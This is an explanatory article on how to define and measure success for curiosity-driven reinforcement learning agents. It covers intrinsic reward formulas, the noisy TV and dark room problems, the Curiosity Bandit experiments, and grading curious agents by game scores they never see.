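# How to Define Success for Machine Curiosity

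## What machine curiosity is

Machine curiosity is any mechanism that makes an artificial agent seek out experiences for what it can learn from them. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot's controller or a program that plays a video game. Most agents learn from a score that their designers supply. A curious agent also computes its own score, from its predictions or its record of where it has been, and this score steers it towards what it has not yet learned. Engineers use curiosity when an agent succeeds at a task too rarely to learn from its successes, or to let it gather general knowledge before anyone gives it a task. Psychologists and neuroscientists use much of the same mathematics to model how animals and children explore.

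A chess program succeeds if it wins, but researchers have not agreed on what a curious program should gain from exploring. A program's curiosity objective is the standard for judging its whole course of exploration afterwards. This objective differs from the score that drives the program's exploration.

### The reinforcement learning loop

Researchers mostly build curious agents with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent observes the *state* of its environment (the situation it is in) and takes an *action*. The environment then passes into a new state, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Learning means changing the policy so as to raise the *return*, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later rewards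 usually counting for less. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, write the return at time t as

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

where R is the reward and γ, the discount rate, is at least 0 and less than 1.

Suppose a robot stands at the closed end of a corridor, in cell 0, and its charger is in cell 10. The robot can step left or right, and a step into the end wall leaves it where it is. Reaching the charger brings a reward of 1; every other step brings 0. With γ = 0.9, a policy that always steps right reaches the charger on the tenth step, for a return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. A policy that takes thirty steps has a return of 0.9²⁹, or about 0.05. Once the robot has reached the charger a few times, a learning algorithm can compare these returns and change the policy to step right more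 often.

But the robot has to find the charger first. Until then every reward is 0, all policies look equally good, and the usual algorithms fall back on random moves. In this corridor, a robot moving at random reaches the charger in 110 steps on average, which is manageable. If every step to the left sent it back to cell 0, it would need 2,046 steps on average, and with the charger in cell 30 it would need more than two billion.

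*Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a physical case of the same problem. A humanoid robot cannot reach a ball, but it can push a joystick that moves a toy crane, and the crane can push the ball. If the robot were rewarded only for the speed of the ball, learning would take a very long time, because most random arm movements miss even the joystick. In the experiment, the robot instead set its own goals for its hand, the joystick and the crane, and spent its time on the goals where it was improving fastest. It began by practising hand movements, which happened to move the joystick. It then practised with the joystick, and within a few hours it had learned to move the ball, although nobody had marked the ball as important.

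An agent can compute its own reward without any change to the reinforcement learning loop. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) points out that the theory does not specify what produces the reward. The standard diagram puts the "critic", which turns states into rewards, in the environment, but in an animal the critic would be part of the nervous system. A learning algorithm therefore works the same way on an extrinsic reward, which the environment or the designer supplies to mark success at a task, and on an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own predictions, memory or options to drive exploration.

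A reward computed inside the agent can still be extrinsic. Oudeyer and Kaplan's *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* gives the example of a child who works hard at homework in the hope of getting a dream job years later. The motive comes from within the child, but it is extrinsic because the work serves a separate end. A robot that rewards itself for a full battery is also extrinsically motivated.

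### Five intrinsic rewards

In the formulas below, s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, and β is a constant that sets the size of the reward.

The simplest intrinsic reward is for novelty. It falls with N(s, a), the number of times the agent has already taken action a in state s. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give one version that shrinks as 1/N and another that shrinks as the square root:

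$$r^i = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}$$

The first visit earns a reward of β, and the hundredth earns a tenth of that. This reward leads an agent to leave familiar places for ones it has rarely visited. In the corridor that sends the robot back to the start, the robot gets rewards it can learn from at cell 1, then at cell 2, long before it gets near the charger. Plain counting fails when the states are camera images, because almost no image occurs twice. Researchers then use "pseudo-counts", which a statistical model estimates from how familiar an image looks.

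Prediction error needs a world model, the agent's learned predictor of what follows from its actions. If f(s, a) is the predicted next state, the reward is the distance between the prediction and what the agent then observed:

$$r^i = \beta\,\lVert f(s,a) - s' \rVert$$

The agent seeks out situations that its world model predicts poorly and moves on once the model predicts them well. If the outcomes are random, the model never learns to predict them, so the agent doesn't move on (the "noisy TV" problem).

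For information gain the agent must hold beliefs, in the form of probabilities p(θ) over possible accounts θ of how its environment works. After each step it revises them by Bayes' rule. The reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the beliefs after the observation and the beliefs before it:

$$r^i = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid s,a,s')\,\log_2 \frac{p(\theta \mid s,a,s')}{p(\theta)}$$

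Suppose the agent thinks a lever is equally likely to always open a door or never open it. The first pull shows which is true and earns 1 bit, so a second pull earns nothing. If the agent already knows that the lever works at random half the time, no pull earns anything, however badly the agent predicts each result. An agent with this reward runs experiments that will resolve its uncertainty. Caron and colleagues proved that bonuses of this type shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain of how its environment works. Exact beliefs require too much computation for large neural networks, so researchers approximate them, for example by training several models and measuring how much their predictions disagree.

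Caron and colleagues also write information gain as a fall in entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty. The two versions agree on average over the possible outcomes, but they can differ on a single observation. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure of one of two accounts, then sees evidence that leaves it at fifty-fifty. Its entropy rises by 0.53 bits, while the divergence is 0.74 bits. The agent therefore loses reward for discovering that it was overconfident under the entropy formula, but gains reward under the divergence.

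Learning progress is the fall in prediction error over a recent stretch of experience. Writing ē for the agent's average error on one kind of situation, and τ for the length of the stretch,

$$r^i = \bar{e}_{t-\tau} - \bar{e}_t$$

Learning progress has to be measured within one kind of situation. Oudeyer and Kaplan describe a robot that tries to predict the movement of a leaf in the wind and then turns to stare at a white wall. Its error drops sharply, so a formula that simply compares successive errors would reward it for learning when it has only changed what it is looking at. To avoid this, one can either compare the error on a single observation before and after the model updates on it, or sort situations into regions and track the error within each. With either fix, the agent practises whatever it is currently getting better at, which has made learning progress popular as a guide to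 what is worth learning.

Empowerment measures how many distinguishable outcomes an agent can reliably bring about from where it is. Formally it is the largest mutual information I, the number of bits that one quantity carries about another, between the agent's actions and the state that results, over all ways p(a) of choosing the actions:

$$r^i = \beta \max_{p(a)} I(a;\, s' \mid s)$$

The action a can also be a sequence of moves. If nothing is random, the mutual information is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. An agent has 2 bits of empowerment at a junction with four exits and none in a locked cell where every action leaves it in place. The agent moves to positions that keep many options open and tends to stay there. Empowerment does not fade with learning, so an agent that knows a building perfectly still has more of it at the junction than in the cell.

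Some researchers don't count empowerment as curiosity. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 intrinsic objectives and classifies only those that depend on the agent's predictions as "curiosity". It puts rewards for rarely visited states in a second family, "entropy", and empowerment in a third, "competency".

### From animals to programs

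Animal experiments contradicted the view, held by many psychologists in the 1930s and 1940s, that bodily needs such as hunger and thirst lie behind all behaviour. Barto recounts experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces before eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new ones. Rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles that brought them no food. Two findings count against the explanation that exploring had become pleasant only because it had led to food in the past. Young animals and children explore very soon after birth, before they could have formed that association. The chance to explore also continues to motivate animals without further pairing with food, whereas a reward that works by association soon loses its effect. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) describes more direct evidence from later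 experiments, in which monkeys chose between two targets with the same chance of a large reward, only one of which revealed in advance how large the reward would be. The monkeys came to prefer the informative target, and in a follow-up study they gave up some juice to see it.

The psychologist Berlyne (1970), in *Curiosidad y exploracion*, the Spanish version of a 1966 essay, traced exploration to properties such as novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity. He called them "collative" because they depend on collating, or comparing, one stimulus with another or with what the animal has met before. He also noted that information theory could help measure them, which made his account useful to programmers. A program can compute how far an image departs from its predictions without identifying what the image shows. Oudeyer and Kaplan later based their definition of intrinsic motivation on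 this independence from meaning.

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, defined curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment". An earlier design of his rewarded a controller whenever its world model made a wrong prediction. As the model improved, the reward shrank and the controller moved on, an effect he called boredom. In a partly random environment, though, the controller would keep returning to whatever was unpredictable. The 1991 design instead rewarded expected improvement in the model. In a test world of 100 states, with some reactions fixed and some random, the model's error fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. He measured that error only on the reactions that were not random, which he could do because he knew which ones they were. This measure can't be used in an environment where nobody knows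 which reactions are random.

In a second line of work, in 2004 and 2005, Andrew Barto, Satinder Singh and colleagues used intrinsic rewards to make agents build reusable skills. They drew on the psychologist Robert White, who had argued in 1959 that animals explore to become competent at dealing with their surroundings. Barto contrasts this with Schmidhuber's view that the sole purpose of intrinsic motivation is to learn a world model that predicts accurately. The field's founders therefore already disagreed about whether curiosity should aim at knowledge or control. Oudeyer and Kaplan catalogued both kinds of reward together, but expressly left aside what behaviour each formula would produce.

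Researchers now also use ideas from machine curiosity to study animals. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses rewards first written for machines, including prediction error, information gain and learning progress, to model how fruit flies explore.

### Specific and diversive curiosity

The everyday word "curiosity" covers two states that psychologists distinguish. Specific curiosity is the desire for a particular piece of information, as when someone reading a detective novel wants to know who committed the crime. Diversive curiosity is a general desire for stimulation, as when a bored train passenger wants something to look at. *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity* (Kidd and Hayden, 2015) illustrates specific curiosity with the puzzle-solving monkeys, and diversive curiosity with rats that prefer the unfamiliar parts of a maze when they have nothing else to do.

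Berlyne, who drew the distinction, used the word "curiosity" only for the discomfort of lacking a definite piece of information. He excluded the second state, the search for stimulation, and thought it had quite different causes. In one of his experiments, people saw a blurred drawing and could press a key to replace it. Preliminary results suggested that a sharp version of the same drawing was a stronger reward than a sharp drawing of something else. Stimulation alone would not explain the difference, since both replacements were new and clear. Kidd and Hayden doubt that anyone can yet draw such boundaries well, so they call curiosity a drive for information, whatever its cause.

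The distinction affects how to tell whether a curious machine has succeeded. Specific curiosity ends when its question is answered. The reader learns who did it and stops wondering, and an observer can check whether the answer was right. Each of the five formulas above assigns a number to whatever the agent encounters. None contains a particular question, so no answer ends the search. Ady and colleagues argue on related grounds that intrinsic rewards match human and animal curiosity poorly, and they propose building specific curiosity into machines instead.

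### A bonus or the only reward

Designers use intrinsic rewards in two ways. They can add the intrinsic reward to the extrinsic one as a bonus, so that the agent maximises

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \left( R_{t+k+1} + \eta\, R^{I}_{t+k+1} \right)$$

where R^I is the intrinsic reward and η its weight. Or they can drop R altogether and let the agent maximise the intrinsic part alone.

A bonus is meant to help the agent do its task, but it can also interfere. As Caron and colleagues note, adding a bonus changes the problem the agent is solving, and one that never fades may keep the agent on a policy that is no longer the best for the task. Designers therefore often shrink η during training or choose an intrinsic reward that fades by itself. In either case, they can test whether the bonus helped by comparing the agent's extrinsic return alone with that of an agent trained without the bonus.

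When the intrinsic reward is the only reward, that comparison is impossible. Keller and colleagues studied agents that explored without any task reward, and they ask how to measure the value of experience gathered this way. If the corridor has no charger, the robot still earns a novelty reward in every cell, and we can add those rewards up, but nothing that happens in the corridor counts as success.

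## Why a high curiosity reward is not success

One could reply that the robot in the empty corridor can be scored by the sum of its novelty rewards, as a player is scored by points in a game. On this view, the agent that collects the most intrinsic reward is the best explorer, and nobody needs a separate curiosity objective.

The case against this view runs as follows:

1. Designers grade an ordinary reinforcement learning agent by its return. The grade is fair because the extrinsic reward depends only on what happens in the environment. Every robot that reaches the charger on the tenth step has a return of 0.39, whatever it knew beforehand.
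2. An intrinsic reward also depends on the learner. Two robots can take identical steps along the corridor and earn different amounts, because one of them has been there before. A single robot earns less and less for the same step as it learns.
3. A high total can therefore come from a great deal of learning or from none. A low total can come from an agent that has mastered its environment or from one that has done nothing.
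4. To tell these cases apart, an observer needs a standard other than the agent's own reward.

Even in a very small example, the total curiosity reward can differ from the amount learned by a factor of hundreds.

### A coin and a rule

Suppose an agent's reward is the squared error of its predictions, and it tosses a fair coin on each of 1,000 steps, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. The agent already knows that the coin is fair, so it predicts 0.5, which gives the lowest squared error on average. Each toss differs from the prediction by 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25. After 1,000 tosses, the agent has a total reward of 250 and has learned nothing.

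Or it can spend its steps on a rule that it doesn't yet know, such as which of two lamps a switch turns on. Its error starts at 0.25 and halves on each visit, so the total stays below 0.5 however long the agent continues:

$$0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + \dots < 0.5$$

By the end the agent predicts the lamps almost perfectly, but it would have earned more than 500 times as much reward by tossing the coin. An agent that maximises this reward will toss the coin, and ranking agents by total reward would put the coin-tosser first.

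Poor learners score even higher. If an agent predicts p for the fair coin, its average squared error is 0.25 + (p − 0.5)². An agent that wrongly predicts 0.9 earns about 410 over the thousand tosses, compared with 250 for an agent that correctly predicts 0.5. With the lamps, an agent whose error shrinks by only a tenth on each visit earns 2.5 in all, five times as much as the fast learner, though both end up knowing the same rule.

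Low totals are just as ambiguous. An agent that mastered the lamps last week earns 0 from them today, and an agent that spends all 1,000 steps facing a blank wall also earns 0.

Prediction error is the intrinsic reward that misleads most easily, but others can mislead too. Learning progress gives no reward for the coin tosses, because the prediction error never falls. On the lamps, it gives the fast learner and the slow one the same total of 0.25, because the error falls by that much for both. But the agent that mastered the lamps last week still gets 0, because the total measures how much the agent's predictions changed, not how good they are. Empowerment doesn't fade with learning, so an agent can keep collecting it at a junction long after it has nothing left to learn there.

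### The noisy TV

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put the equivalent of a coin toss in a maze. Their agents earned a reward of −log p, where p is the probability that the agent's world model had given to what happened next. (In practice they used squared error, a special case.) Even if the world model is perfect, the reward for a random outcome doesn't fall to zero, but on average equals the outcome's entropy. A fair coin earns the agent 1 bit per toss for ever, and a television that jumps to one of 32 equally likely channels earns it 5 bits per button press. An agent with this reward should therefore seek out whatever is most random, as in the noisy TV thought experiment.

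Burda and colleagues had not seen the problem in the games they studied, so they designed a test for it in a maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and everything else earned 0. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, while agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if the experiment ran long enough.

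One of the two versions tested had some protection against noise. It described each image by features that help infer the agent's last action, which should filter out anything the agent cannot influence. This version did not filter out the television either, presumably because the agent's own action changed the channel.

The result is milder than the thought experiment, in which the television is irresistible. These agents also had a goal reward, which gave them a reason to leave the television, so the test doesn't show what a purely curious agent would have done. But without a goal in the maze, an agent watching the television would have had a high total reward, and the researchers would have had no other score to reveal the damage. Calling that behavior a failure requires a standard other than the agent's reward.

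Burda and colleagues point out that an agent can fall into the same trap without real randomness if its learning algorithm is poor, its model is too simple or it sees only part of the environment. For example, the order of a shuffled pack of cards is fixed, but an agent that can't see the order will find each card as surprising as if it were drawn at random.

### The dark room

Reversing the sign of the reward causes the opposite failure. An agent rewarded for *low* prediction error does best where nothing happens. Critics have raised this objection to the free-energy principle, a theory particularly associated with Karl Friston, which holds that all living things act to minimise surprise. (Free energy is never smaller than surprise, so lowering it limits surprise.) If the theory were right, the critics argue, animals would find a dark, quiet room and stay there.

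Thornton, Friston and Clark debate the objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), written as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on what the organism expects. A dark room has a low H(s), the entropy of the sensations s taken by themselves, but organisms minimise H(s | m), their average surprise given a model m.

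For example, suppose an animal's model gives complete darkness and silence a probability of one in a thousand at any moment, and each of sixteen everyday sights about one in sixteen. A moment in the dark room then carries about 10 bits of surprise and an everyday sight about 4, so the animal lowers its surprise by leaving. For a cave-dwelling species the numbers would be reversed, and Friston notes that such species do stay in the dark.

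This reply gets the animal out of the room, but everything now depends on the model. Thornton, the theorist, illustrates the difficulty with four imaginary robots that are supposed to film a football match. All four minimise surprise, but each calculates probabilities in its own way, and a pink blob appears in the corner of the picture:

- MIN1 bases its probabilities on how light falls on solid objects. It finds the blob mildly surprising and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view of its edge.
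- MIN2 uses the statistics of the image itself, finds nothing odd about a blob and does nothing.
- MIN3 expects every patch of colour to have a texture. It wanders round the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room, and that is the least surprising thing it can look at.
- MIN4 understands football matches much as people do. It recognises the blob as a pink elephant standing on the pitch, and flees.

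None of this behaviour produces good footage. The philosopher Clark concludes that one has to assume a job for the robots and a period over which to assess them, and that the theory supplies neither. Friston answers that the theory does supply the job, which is "to minimize free-energy over time, nothing more, and nothing less". This answer has some force for animals, because an animal can die from a surprise, so its survival is an external test of its model. A camera robot faces no such test. MIN2 has very little surprise but takes no useful pictures, which is a failure only to someone who wants the match filmed.

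Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), also argue that hunger alone would not drive a surprise-minimiser out of the room, because the course of hunger is easy to predict. Defenders of the theory must therefore say that people predict they will not linger in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone object that this is either false, since few people make such predictions, or trivially true, since a theorist could explain any behaviour by saying that the person predicted it. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), reply that an agent has to minimise surprise over the long run, not just from moment to moment. The long-run mathematics includes a term for expected information gain, so the agent leaves the room to learn about the world, even if that makes its predictions worse for a while. The reply seems sound as far as it goes, but the agent now leaves because of information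 gain, so low surprise in the present is no longer its measure of success.

### The Curiosity Bandit

Hardly anyone would praise an agent for watching static or sitting in the dark. Most curious agents do something less absurd, and then it is much harder to say which of them has done well. Ady and Pilarski, in *Comparing Reinforcement Learning Methods for Computational Curiosity through Behavioural Analysis* (2017), built a very simple environment in which to compare them. They called it the Curiosity Bandit. (A "bandit", after the slot machine, is a decision problem with a single state and several actions to choose from.) Each of its three actions produces a number:

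- the random action gives any number between −1 and 1, all equally likely;
- the constant action always gives 0;
- the sinusoidal action gives sin(0.001t) at step t, a smooth wave that takes about 6,283 steps to rise, fall and return.

The agent has two parts. One part predicts, for each action a, the discounted sum Q(a) of the numbers that will follow. After receiving a number r and choosing its next action a′, it computes its error

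$$\delta = r + \gamma\, Q(a') - Q(a)$$

with γ = 0.9, and moves Q(a) a tenth of the way towards the value it has just sampled. The other part chooses the actions. It tries to maximise a curiosity reward that the agent calculates from δ, except that one time in ten it picks an action at random. Ady and Pilarski kept all of this fixed and changed only the formula for the curiosity reward. The four formulas led to four patterns of behaviour.

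| Curiosity reward | What earns it | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | A large error in either direction | Favoured the random action, with bursts of the sinusoidal one at the wave's crests and troughs |
| Signed error | An outcome better than the prediction | Chose the sinusoidal action at the crests and the constant one at the troughs |
| Learning progress | A fall in error over a recent stretch | Turned to the sinusoidal action in short bursts at the crests and troughs |
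| Unexpected demon error | An average error that is large for its usual spread | Chose the constant action on either side of each trough and the sinusoidal one on either side of each crest |

("Demon" is a name for a single prediction learner in a system that runs many of them.)

Some of these patterns are not obvious from the formulas. The errors are largest at the wave's crests and troughs, even though the wave changes fastest as it passes through zero, because the agent adjusts its estimates slowly. With signed error, the constant action becomes attractive at the troughs because the agent's estimate for it includes what the sinusoidal action might bring next. This makes the estimate too low, so a 0 is better than the agent expected. With learning progress, the constant action keeps giving small, shrinking improvements, and the sinusoidal action beats them only briefly.

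Ady and Pilarski don't say which agent was most successful, and their set-up gives no way to tell. There is only one state, so no agent can visit more places than another. The four curiosity totals are not comparable, because the demon error is a ratio and the absolute error is not. The numbers from the bandit could serve as an extrinsic score, and a fifth agent that tried to maximise them followed the wave while it was high. But that score would only measure success at a task the curious agents didn't have.

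The agent keeps only one number for each action, so it cannot represent a wave. If it kept choosing the sinusoidal action, that number would lag behind the wave, and the agent would never learn the pattern. Intuition still favours this action, which is neither trivial nor random. Ady (2023) acknowledges in *Specific Machine Curiosity* that the design of these bandits relies on human intuition about which choices are curious.

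A later bandit does have a winner. Ady and colleagues gave each action its own target for the agent to predict. In one version some targets were noisy, one stayed constant and one drifted over time. They then graded the agent on all N targets at once:

$$\text{MSE}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat{C}_{t,i} - \mathbb{E}[C_{t,i}]\right)^2$$

Here Ĉ is the agent's estimate of a target and E[C] is the target's true average at that moment. A fair coin that the agent understands has an error of 0 on this measure, because the estimate of 0.5 equals the true average, even though each toss differs from the estimate by 0.5. The measure lets Ady define correct behaviour as concentrating on the target that drifts. When the predictors could adjust their own learning rates, rewarding unexpected demon error led to this behaviour, while rewarding expected error alone led the agent to choose all the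 targets equally often.

The agent never receives this grade and couldn't calculate it, because it doesn't have the true averages. The experimenters know them because they wrote the program that generates the targets. The standard comes from outside the agent, as it did in Schmidhuber's early test, which counted errors only on reactions he knew were not random.

### What an agent is curious about, and why it is curious

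*Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) separates what an agent is curious about from why it is curious. The intrinsic reward defines what the agent is curious about, and steers it at each step towards novelty, surprise or whatever else the formula contains. The curiosity objective is why the agent is curious, and an observer can apply it only after a long series of actions, looking at the whole environment. Similarly, a taste for sweetness guides an animal from one bite to the next, but the purpose of that taste is nourishment. An artificial sweetener satisfies the taste without nourishing the animal, much as the noisy TV supplies prediction error without knowledge.

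Designers can easily overlook the second question. As Ady observes, to build a curious agent from intrinsic rewards, a designer must first choose a measure of curiosity, which the agent then maximises. If the designer then reports that measure as the result, they have replaced the "why" with the "what" without any argument for doing so.

Gruaz and colleagues measured success separately from reward in a simulation. They generated environments of 100 states, arranged as rooms and corridors, and ran agents with six different intrinsic rewards in them for 2,000 steps. They graded every agent on how many states it had failed to visit, how far its estimates of the environment's transition probabilities were from the true ones, and how unevenly it had spread its visits. In some environments one room was partly random, so an action could take the agent to a neighbouring state it had not chosen. Agents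 that sought surprise tended to stay in that room even after they had learned enough about the environment, and they scored badly on evenness. This is the noisy TV problem again, but here the researchers could detect it without putting a goal in the maze, because they had stated beforehand what exploration was for.

The distinction also lets a designer fix the "why" first and then search for the intrinsic reward that serves it best. Researchers call this the optimal reward framework.

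### Whether information gain is its own standard

Someone might accept all this for prediction error and still make an exception for information gain. The coin can't fool it, since an agent that knows the coin is fair gains nothing from another toss. Its total also has a precise meaning. If an agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, then on average, over the outcomes that the agent itself considers possible,

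$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r^i_t\Big] = H_{\text{start}} - \mathbb{E}\left[H_{\text{end}}\right]$$

where the reward is in bits and H is the entropy of the agent's beliefs about how its environment works. The agent can expect to earn exactly as much as its uncertainty falls, and never more than the uncertainty it began with. A high total would then mean a lot of learning, and a separate standard would be unnecessary.

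This is the best argument for using an intrinsic reward as a grade, but it has several weaknesses. The equation holds only on average. In a single run, misleading evidence can lower an agent's confidence from 90 to 50 per cent and earn it 0.74 bits. Better evidence then restores its confidence to 90 per cent and earns it another 0.53 bits. The agent has then earned 1.27 bits in total, but its beliefs are the same as at the start. The total also depends on what the agent knew at the start, so an agent that its designer has already taught everything will earn nothing.

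A more serious weakness of total information gain is that it counts every bit the same. Suppose a room has 1,000 random digits on the wall and two levers, one of which opens the only door. Reading the digits provides about 3,300 bits, while finding the right lever provides 1. An agent that reads the wall and never touches the levers therefore scores thousands of times higher than one that opens the door. A designer may be happy with that, but the designer has to decide what the agent ought to learn, because the formula doesn't specify that. The neuroscientist Kenji Doya, whom Ady quotes, said the "killer problem" of designing curiosity is that agents will try to learn every detail of the world, though most of it has nothing to do with their lives.

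Simulations by Gruaz and colleagues show that seeking information gain is not best for every objective. With few exceptions, agents that sought information gain did best at discovering states and at modelling the environment, but agents that sought novelty consistently visited states more evenly. Novelty-seeking agents also did best at discovering states when one room was a "sink", with 50 extra one-way connections leading into it. An agent that seeks information gain tries every action it hasn't tried before, and in those environments many of the untried actions led back to the sink.

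A defender of information gain could answer that evenness is a bad objective, because an agent has no reason to return to a place it has already learned. Gruaz and colleagues chose evenness because the world changes, and an agent that settles in one region will miss whatever appears in the others. Both positions are reasonable, but the disagreement is about what exploration is for, a question information gain was supposed to make unnecessary. A designer can fairly use information gain to grade an agent if he or she wants it to become certain about a particular set of hypotheses and cares about all of them equally, but that is a choice of curiosity objective.

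### Whether reward is enough

The opposite objection is that curiosity has no success of its own to measure. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities, including knowledge and learning, can all be understood as "subserving the maximisation of reward". If they are right, an agent explores because exploring will eventually raise its return, and its curiosity should be judged by that return. On this view, the robot in the corridor did well to look around because there was a charger to find, and without a charger there would be no basis for judging its curiosity.

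This objection doesn't make total intrinsic reward a measure of success. If curiosity is only a means to extrinsic reward, then extrinsic reward is the curiosity objective, and the sum of an agent's prediction errors doesn't measure it. Silver and colleagues would disagree with someone who values knowledge for its own sake about the purpose of curiosity, but both would need a standard other than the agent's intrinsic reward.

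The standard is often harder to find than the objection suggests. Suppose two robots spend a day exploring a building before anyone has given them a task. One learns where the doors and stairs are, and the other watches a television. That evening both have a return of 0. Their returns may differ once someone sets a task, but how much will depend on the task. Knowing where the stairs are will help a robot fetch a parcel from the third floor, but not report what was on television. So to grade the day's exploration by reward, one must first specify which rewards may come later and how likely each is, and the hypothesis that reward is enough doesn't settle that.

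Researchers also disagree about whether one number can represent everything an agent should achieve. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) responds directly to Silver and colleagues on this point. If an agent has several goals that can't be combined on a single scale, its exploration may serve one well and another badly, and there will be no overall return to grade it by.

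Extrinsic reward works well as a grade for curiosity when the environment already has a reward that the agent doesn't receive. An experimenter can let the agent explore on curiosity alone and keep a hidden record of the extrinsic reward it happens to collect. Video games make this easy because they already keep score, and Burda and colleagues graded purely curious agents this way on 48 Atari games.

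## Judging curiosity by game score

The commonest proxy for a curiosity objective is a game score that the agent never sees. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises the first of these two sums, and the experimenter reports the second:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k} \gamma^k R^{I}_{t+k+1}\Big] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k} R_{t+k+1}\Big]$$

Judging curiosity by game score solves several of the problems with total intrinsic reward. A coin-tosser can't inflate its score by tossing more coins, and agents with different intrinsic rewards get scores in the same units. The game's designers also set the scoring rules long before anyone used them to test curiosity.

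### Playing 54 environments without a reward

Burda and colleagues ran the first large study of this kind in 2018. They used 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated robots, and the maze from the noisy TV test, with and without the television. The intrinsic reward was always prediction error, but the researchers varied what the agent had to predict. One version predicted "inverse-dynamics features", which help infer the agent's last action. Another predicted "random features", the output of a neural network whose weights stay at their random starting values. A third predicted raw pixels and did badly everywhere, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated its errors.

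The researchers compared the curious agents with one that acted at random. The curious agent outscored the random one in 75 per cent of the Atari games with inverse-dynamics features, and in 70 per cent with random features. For most of the training period, the figures were nearer 71 and 67 per cent. If curiosity were unrelated to score and each game were a coin toss, the curious agent would beat the random one in about 24 of the 48 games. It would win 36 or more, or at least 75 per cent, less than once in a thousand tries, so the connection between curiosity and score looks real. Random play is a weak baseline, but in some games the curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the score itself.

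In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random agents. Burda and colleagues suggest that the game's points may have little to do with what the agent explores, or that the agent may explore inefficiently. Only inefficient exploration is a failure of curiosity, but we can't tell from a low score which explanation is right.

In Breakout, curiosity does earn points. The player bats a ball at a wall of bricks, and every brick the ball hits disappears and adds to the score. As the ball removes more bricks, the remaining pattern gets more complicated and harder to predict, so the agent's intrinsic reward rises with its score. When the agent runs out of lives, the game restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. A curious agent keeps the ball in play to avoid that reset, and collects points as a by-product.

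To test this fairly, Burda and colleagues had to change the learning algorithm. Most algorithms receive a signal when a game ends and count no reward after it, which alone can teach an agent to survive. Suppose the reward is a constant 1 per step and γ = 0.99. An agent that never dies has a return of 100, while one that dies after ten steps has a return of about 9.6. The agent will learn to stay alive, which is enough for a high score in Breakout, even though its reward carries no information about the game. With a constant negative reward, it would learn to die as fast as possible. The researchers removed the signal, so that death became an ordinary transition to the first screen of the next game. The constant reward then gives a return of 100 whatever the agent does. The curious agents still avoided dying, because death sent them back to a part of the game they could already predict.

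In Pong, a curious agent playing the built-in opponent had longer and longer games while its score levelled off, because it was learning to keep the ball bouncing rather than to win points. The researchers then had curious agents control both paddles. Every point for one side was now a point against the other, and neither side was trying to win, so the score was meaningless and they measured the length of the games instead. The rallies eventually became so long that the Atari emulator failed: the background cycled through random colours and the agents' actions had no effect.

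The researchers judged the two robots in other ways. One robot had a paddle and two balls, and they counted bounces as a sign of how much it interacted with the balls. It learned to intercept and strike them. The other was an "ant" with eight movable joints on a racetrack. The ant is usually rewarded for distance along the track, but a curious ant has no reason to prefer that direction, so the researchers relied mainly on video, in which they saw something like walking.

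Another difficulty is that a game score measures the performance of the whole agent, and curiosity is only one part of it. In Super Mario Bros., the agent explored much more of the game when the researchers trained it on 2,048 parallel copies instead of 128. With 2,048 copies, it reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The curiosity reward was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from more stable training.

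Burda and colleagues call the game score "just a proxy for pure exploration", because a game's rewards could be arbitrary. A purely curious agent never sees the score. If Breakout deducted a point for every brick, the agent would play exactly as before, but its result would change from one of the best to one of the worst.

### Whether games are a special case

The researchers suggest that seeking novelty often raises the score because game designers are very good at setting up a curriculum that guides players through a game. In a typical game, new scenery and new enemies lie behind obstacles, and the score rises as the player gets past them. Failure sends the player back to familiar ground, so an agent rewarded for seeing something new has to make progress.

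*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes one example of designing games this way, a set of puzzle games for testing AI systems. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public try each game, and the studio considers it for the test only if at least two of them finish every level. Otherwise it goes back to its designer. Each game in the set is therefore one that some people can learn by exploring.

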